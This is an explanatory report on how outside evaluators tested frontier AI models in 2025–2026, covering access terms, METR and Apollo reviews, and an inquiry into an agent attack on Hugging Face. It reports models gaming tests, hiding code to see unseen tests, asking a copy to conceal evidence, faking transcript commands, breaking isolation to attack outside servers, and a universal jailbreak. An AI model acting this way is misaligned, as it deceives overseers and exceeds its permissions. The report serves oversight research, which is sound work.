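OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered this question, and neither chose level 4 or 5. In the December 2025 edition, the deepest access any company reported was still level 3, which is roughly what Charnock and colleagues call AL1. Their lowest level also calls for at least 20 business days, so even the longest test of GPT-5 was too short to meet it.

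OpenAI's testers finished after the company's staff were already using GPT-5 widely, so the tests could inform the decision to sell the model but not the decision to use it internally. xAI and Z.ai reported that testing finished before wide internal use.

### What the survey answers leave out

Survey answers like these depend on how each company understands the question. Zhipu ticked "yes" when the Institute asked whether it had commissioned independent testing, then explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. Yet it also reported that an evaluator had had access for more than three weeks. When asked about publication, it said both that it would reproduce evaluators' reports without redactions and that it would publish them after possible redactions. Both could be true for different evaluators, but nobody can ask the evaluators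 because Zhipu did not name them.

The access questions also ask for the maximum, so an answer of "more than two weeks" gives the longest time any one evaluator had, and the others may have had a few days. OpenAI's answer about GPT-5 covers nine organisations, which the company has said elsewhere received different kinds of access. Testers in cybersecurity and biology used models with and without safeguards, while several others could read the chain of thought. The survey's five access levels don't cover chain of thought, so it understates what METR and Apollo Research received.

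The survey also doesn't show what evaluators asked for and didn't get. A developer that turned down ten requests for activations would give the same answers as one that never received any.

Some differences between companies do seem informative, because a developer gains little by inventing them. Google reported that evaluators had higher usage limits than paying customers, though not unlimited use, and that it did not log or keep their prompts or the model's replies unless they had agreed to share them. OpenAI offered not to store test data on request, where this was technically possible. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers not to store or analyse outsiders' test data without permission, so a regulator could compare what the companies reported with what they do.

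### What evaluators sign

Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, which it published in November 2025, show how much of the published record it controls. Testers may use their results for research or academic publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval. Under the contracts, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any model it hasn't released and whatever the tester created or discovered by using that model.

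The contract treats each version and snapshot as a separate model. A tester who measured what GPT-5 could do with its safeguards removed would therefore still need OpenAI's approval to publish after the launch, because OpenAI never released that version to the public. The tester could rerun the test on the public model and publish freely, but that model might refuse to answer the questions.

The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester can't publish the contract to show what OpenAI allowed unless OpenAI agrees. In one of the excerpts, information stays confidential for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret, and a model may be obsolete within one.

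OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. It also told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appear in a system card, though it lets evaluators fact-check its summaries beforehand.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without safeguards, and let it read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running coding agents, and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had written for its pilot Frontier Risk Report in May. METR could use the model only through OpenAI's interface.

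METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR calculated three estimates:

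- Counting every detected cheat as a failure, which is METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting the cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores OpenAI had shared with it, that the model wasn't far ahead of others on software and research tasks. An outsider with only the ordinary interface would have had neither those scores nor the raw reasoning.

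METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour OpenAI had told it about inside the company, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasons that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This inference is fairly weak, since a monitor that catches careless misbehaviour may still miss a model that takes care to hide it. METR itself warns that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

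OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

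### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR far more information about its models, though not access to their internals. The company writes reports on sabotage risk, the chance that one of its models, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. METR checks the argument in these reports and publishes its own assessment.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its teams, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher risk level. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR's assessment depended on, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. METR published the questions, but Anthropic's answers remain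 confidential.

In one answer, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The pressure mattered because a model that has learned to keep bad reasoning out of its chain of thought is harder to monitor. METR uncovered the problem with a written question, without anyone outside Anthropic having to examine the model's activations.

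The correction still relied on Anthropic to investigate itself honestly. METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it used those estimates to judge how capable the model was likely to be.

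The second review went faster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR submitted its assessment for Anthropic's approval three weeks later. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers made METR more confident while others made it less so. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than its published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments in the report.

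METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as such. METR also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

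Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous hidden goals relied partly on interpretability work on the model. METR rated this claim "agree", but the only non-public evidence it lists is redacted passages, a draft review and written answers. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it could rerun the interpretability experiments or read the activations itself. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues use, METR had information close to the deepest level but no corresponding access to the model. Its agreement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's argument is coherent than that the measurements were right.

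METR also checked the five redactions in the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. It judged that none of the redactions significantly affected the public's understanding of the risk.

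Anthropic had a general veto over publication of this second review. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and wants future reviews to allow only redactions. METR (2026) published two versions of the review on March 12, one for each draft of the report it had seen, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later draft. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, again drew on the redacted passages and private answers from the Opus 4.6 review.

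### The British and American institutes

Governments got early access to models through voluntary agreements. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would be able to test the company's next major model before release. OpenAI already had a similar partnership with Britain's AI safety institute, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*. The article also raised the concern that OpenAI might use the relationship to influence the rules, since it had just endorsed a bill that would give the American institute a role in writing them.

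The two institutes have since tested several models. For o3, the American institute examined cyber and biological abilities, while the British institute also looked at chemical risks, the model's ability to act on its own and an early version of the safeguards. The British institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, and changed features of the test scenarios to see which affected the model's behaviour. None of the accounts of these tests describes access to activations or weights, even though a national testing body could probably protect them better than a small nonprofit.

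Developers decide who gets access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Anthropic limited its Mythos model in spring 2026 to American organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about being left behind. The same article says that CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, reportedly had no access.

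GPT-5.5 was then one of the most capable models at cyberattacks. The UK institute found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats those safeguards across many requests.

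OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But the UK institute couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The newsletter Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and that no rule required the company to wait. Transformer doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. The new safeguards may have worked, and OpenAI also monitors users' requests and bans accounts that raise too many warnings.

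To check the fix, the institute needed a working copy of the final safeguards and enough time to attack them. Both count as black-box access, so deeper access to the model's internals wouldn't have solved this problem. An agreement that guarantees a retest after any major repair might help more here than one that grants access to activations.

The UK institute's jailbreak test also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the malicious cyber requests used to measure the technique, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). This is reasonable for finding out whether safeguards fail, but a developer that knows the questions could tune its filters to them. Google's trial of secure enclaves addresses that weakness, because the company couldn't see the outside testers' prompts. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Google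 researchers who ran the trial expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### OpenAI's review of its testing rules

Evaluators most often get access to a model with its safeguards off. This access caused problems in July 2026, when OpenAI's models reached outside systems during two partners' cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incidents on August 4.

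The UK institute had asked agents to break into a simulated network and had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them exactly how they could use that access. The institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour.

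The other partner, the security company Irregular, believed that its test had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring, when to stop a test, and incident reporting. The announcement set no new rules. OpenAI said it wanted to keep the value of rigorous independent testing, but a stricter process for weakening safeguards could easily mean that fewer evaluators get the versions they need. Neither incident involved reading a model's internals, which doesn't require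 connecting the model to anything.

In September OpenAI followed with principles for outside evaluation during training, internal use and public release. It envisaged several evaluations running in parallel, some lasting weeks or months. They would cover its safety arguments, its main safeguards, dangerous abilities and serious incidents. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that access must be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property limits. These principles would still give OpenAI good grounds to refuse access to activations whenever it considers them a trade secret.

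OpenAI's earlier playbook on writing up evaluations, from May 2026, has a similar gap. It recommends that evaluators report what they tested, with what tools and budget, and how they checked for cheating and sandbagging. This is useful advice. When METR tested GPT-5.4, for example, a person reviewing the runs found cheating that cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. But the playbook doesn't recommend that evaluators state what access they requested but didn't get, or who approved the text.

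### Has an outsider worked with a closed model's internals?

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. In their published accounts of later tests, METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes report reading text, including raw chain of thought, but not reading activations, steering a closed model or handling its weights. Contracts like OpenAI's keep their own terms confidential, so such work could have happened without being made public.

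The chain of thought is the closest that evaluators have come to white-box access. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used it in their tests since GPT-5. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, it told the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. Without the reasoning text, the result would have looked more reassuring than it was.

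Fine-tuning has mostly stayed inside the companies as well. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks because, it said, few organisations outside the major companies have the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI changed the training in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers checked OpenAI's experiment rather than running their own, much as METR did with Anthropic's.

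Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, would go further. Its researchers are to have access to internal signals from training runs, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire intends to publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work.

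## Outside investigators inside the laboratories in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most outside evaluators tested closed models remotely, as METR (2026) did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Starting in July, OpenAI and then Anthropic agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. How much these outsiders can learn and tell the public depends on who chooses them, what they can access, whom they can speak to, who pays them and who can remove material from their reports.

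### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. METR called for independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, or at least to review the companies' own investigations, The Decoder reported. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry.

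*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. No regulator or court had appointed them, so they could see only what OpenAI was willing to show them.

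The agreement let the investigators ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how much they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, and the others resemble ones that METR had already proposed for inquiries like this. OpenAI's question was fair, because perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

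The agreement also left out three questions METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The inquiry could therefore establish what the agents did over about a week, but not whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

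The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the last visit it added a set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together came to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

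The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they used to check whether the transcripts they got from OpenAI were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't edited the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

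About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigators couldn't use this model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't run experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task to see whether it still cheated. Apollo Research's edits to o3's reasoning show how much such experiments can reveal beyond transcripts. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and got it several times. Their main evidence was text, and they had no access to the internal model's activations.

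The investigators asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers and talked with nine of them in some depth. OpenAI paid no fee, because METR's policy is not to take payment for such work, but it gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee of that size, because they spent the credits on the inquiry itself.

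OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an agreed description of the cut, and they wrote that it had not. One cut they describe removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model, because the company considered those details its intellectual property. The agreement had already excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour, so the public learned very little about the behaviour's origins. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

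OpenAI published its own account of the incident, drawing partly on the outside inquiry. The investigators had not seen that account before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

### AI agents read most of the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, enough to read about three of the 1,300 transcripts if each were a million tokens long.

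The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often split the work among further agents, and checked as much as they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators missed some of the agents' mistakes at first and expect that they never caught others. Greenblatt later complained on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

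GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Some agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and at least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

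These problems affect some findings more than others. The finding about the message board's size is fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives is less reliable, because it depends on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

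Despite these weaknesses, the inquiry gave the public far more detail about a developer's internal failures than it usually gets. Wijk and colleagues think they could not have done the inquiry in the time available without AI agents.

### A second team with deeper access

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate exercise, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Between July 21 and August 11, they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified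 this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on October 22, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, these researchers couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of a flaw in a monitoring system could help an attacker or a future model exploit it. But this reason applies much less once OpenAI has fixed the flaw, and it doesn't explain why evaluators shouldn't say that a redaction exists. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in the future.

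Deeper access for investigators doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. In these two exercises, the researchers who could read OpenAI's code published less than those who could only ask for data.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Among other measures, he proposed that all frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models were pursuing the goals their developers intended. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic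 picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

"Employee-like" access is a demanding standard because employees can usually read internal messages, talk to colleagues without arranging it first, and stay long enough to notice changes. It is also vague, because employees can't necessarily open everything. OpenAI's researchers had no access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the employee-level access that Anthropic later gave METR excluded the model's architecture, according to NDTV. An evaluator with an employee's access could therefore still be unable to examine a particular model's activations.

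In late September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI has described its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", ITPro reports. That is a narrower promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by having outsiders test its safety controls for a few weeks, without giving anyone an employee's view of how it makes decisions.

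### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator within a week of Amodei's essay. The company announced on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, try to make them misbehave, and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff.

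On paper, this goes further than anything earlier in the record. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were still under discussion, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement specifies whom evaluators can speak to but not who can cut material from their reports.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a common pool. The partnership isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture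 planned to do similar work for other developers.

The two companies were already close business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture was to give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two firms were launching a joint service for companies' chief information officers.

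On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or make its payment depend on its findings. They added that the companies' evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them"; Accenture has such business with Anthropic.

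A damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales, since Accenture advises clients on using the model. This conflict of interest exists even if everyone at Accenture acts in good faith. Evaluators have some discretion over which problem to look into next and how strongly to word a conclusion, and a commercial partner has a reason to be lenient. However, Accenture is large enough to staff evaluations at several developers at once, which small nonprofits may struggle to do.

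Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it meets the letter's standard on payment more easily than Accenture does. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people know enough about these models to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another, so a rule against all personal ties could leave hardly anyone eligible. Commercial ties are easier to define, and companies can disclose or end them.

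### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the case involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

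Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

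Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. In a joint letter on October 8, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors into the company.

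OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and wrote that the company is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the three researchers that keeping models' reasoning monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said that OpenAI was about to finish its contracts with outside assessors.

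Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI didn't describe the further breach, and it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects employees but also prevents outsiders from checking its account. The researchers can only report what managers told them, and what they say about the company's motive is a belief. Neither account rules out that the researchers both shared something against the rules and were inconvenient critics.

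For outside investigators, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than whether the dismissal was justified. The Hugging Face inquiry benefited from employees' willingness to talk, and Wijk and colleagues thanked them for it. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over his communications with METR, but not what he said wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible next time. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by publishing a general rule on what staff may discuss with assessors, without revealing anything about the three cases.

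### The agreements of November 16

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first phase of embedded assessment. The terms differ considerably among the four organizations. Some of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

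| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Find misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour |
| Length | Four months, six people | Not given | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not given |
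| What it can open | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning text, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| Staff it can speak to | A list approved by OpenAI, to which Apollo can suggest names | Not given | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not given |
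| What the public gets | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Not given | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to state what it couldn't see | Yes | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its researchers will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The researchers can query checkpoints and see results from reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and the available reasoning text, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can limit the work to agreed models and periods. It can also withhold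 information that it can't technically provide, that poses a security risk or that counts as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

A rule against hiding unfavourable data is hard to enforce when trade secrets are exempt, but Apollo's right to report gaps partly makes up for this. Each of its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers its freedom to explain its working conditions essential to the deal.

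If an OpenAI employee tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this based on that conversation alone. It has to find independent evidence, perhaps in the monitoring records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but might not learn what it was. This is still better than the terms of the summer's monitoring exercise, under which the researchers couldn't disclose the redactions.

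The list of approved staff works less well. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to send follow-up questions on confidential matters through OpenAI. These rules let OpenAI track who has disclosed what, which a company worried about leaks would reasonably want. But they would also identify an employee with something awkward to report, only weeks after the October dismissals.

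### METR's proposal and what METR got

In October METR published its own proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models. It wanted to broadly survey misbehaviour by a developer's AI agents to work out the worst outcomes they could plausibly cause. According to thezvi, it also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote that outside experimenters should "ideally" have access comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions, covering the company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools.

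The November agreement covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities, search the run's transcripts, and test its checkpoints for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two sides had also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but hadn't settled its scope.

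METR still has more access than it did in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it couldn't ask how training had produced the agents' behaviour. It will now be able to read what a model did during training and query versions of it from different stages, so it could see when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Because this access covers only one run, METR can't tell whether the same behaviour appeared in others. A survey of several smaller runs might reveal more about patterns than a thorough study of the largest, although the largest run probably produced the model with the most dangerous abilities.

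Apollo and METR's direct access to the models apparently consists of sending queries and reading the results, roughly the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. They also get a great deal of information about the models, which is outside-the-box access, but there is no mention of activations. Goodfire is the exception, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined. Under these agreements, Goodfire has the deepest view of the models, but its work is the least like an independent audit. Its findings about internals will also be hard for anyone else to check.

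### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers objected that the agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which show what staff thought before anyone knew an outsider would ask. Von Arx also values open-ended interviews because employees point out things investigators have missed, which is less likely when the interviewees are pre-approved.

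thezvi welcomes the work but calls the access "nothing like employee level". He points out that Amodei's proposal was for permanent evaluators who would check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, whereas OpenAI has set up short pilots and given none of the four that task. He also finds it telling that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord and not Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom he quotes, finds METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

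The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his description.

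Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. The complaint about different terms is only partly convincing, because an assessor of training runs needs different things from an assessor of published tests. But that doesn't explain why Apollo should be able to report on gaps in its access if the others can't.

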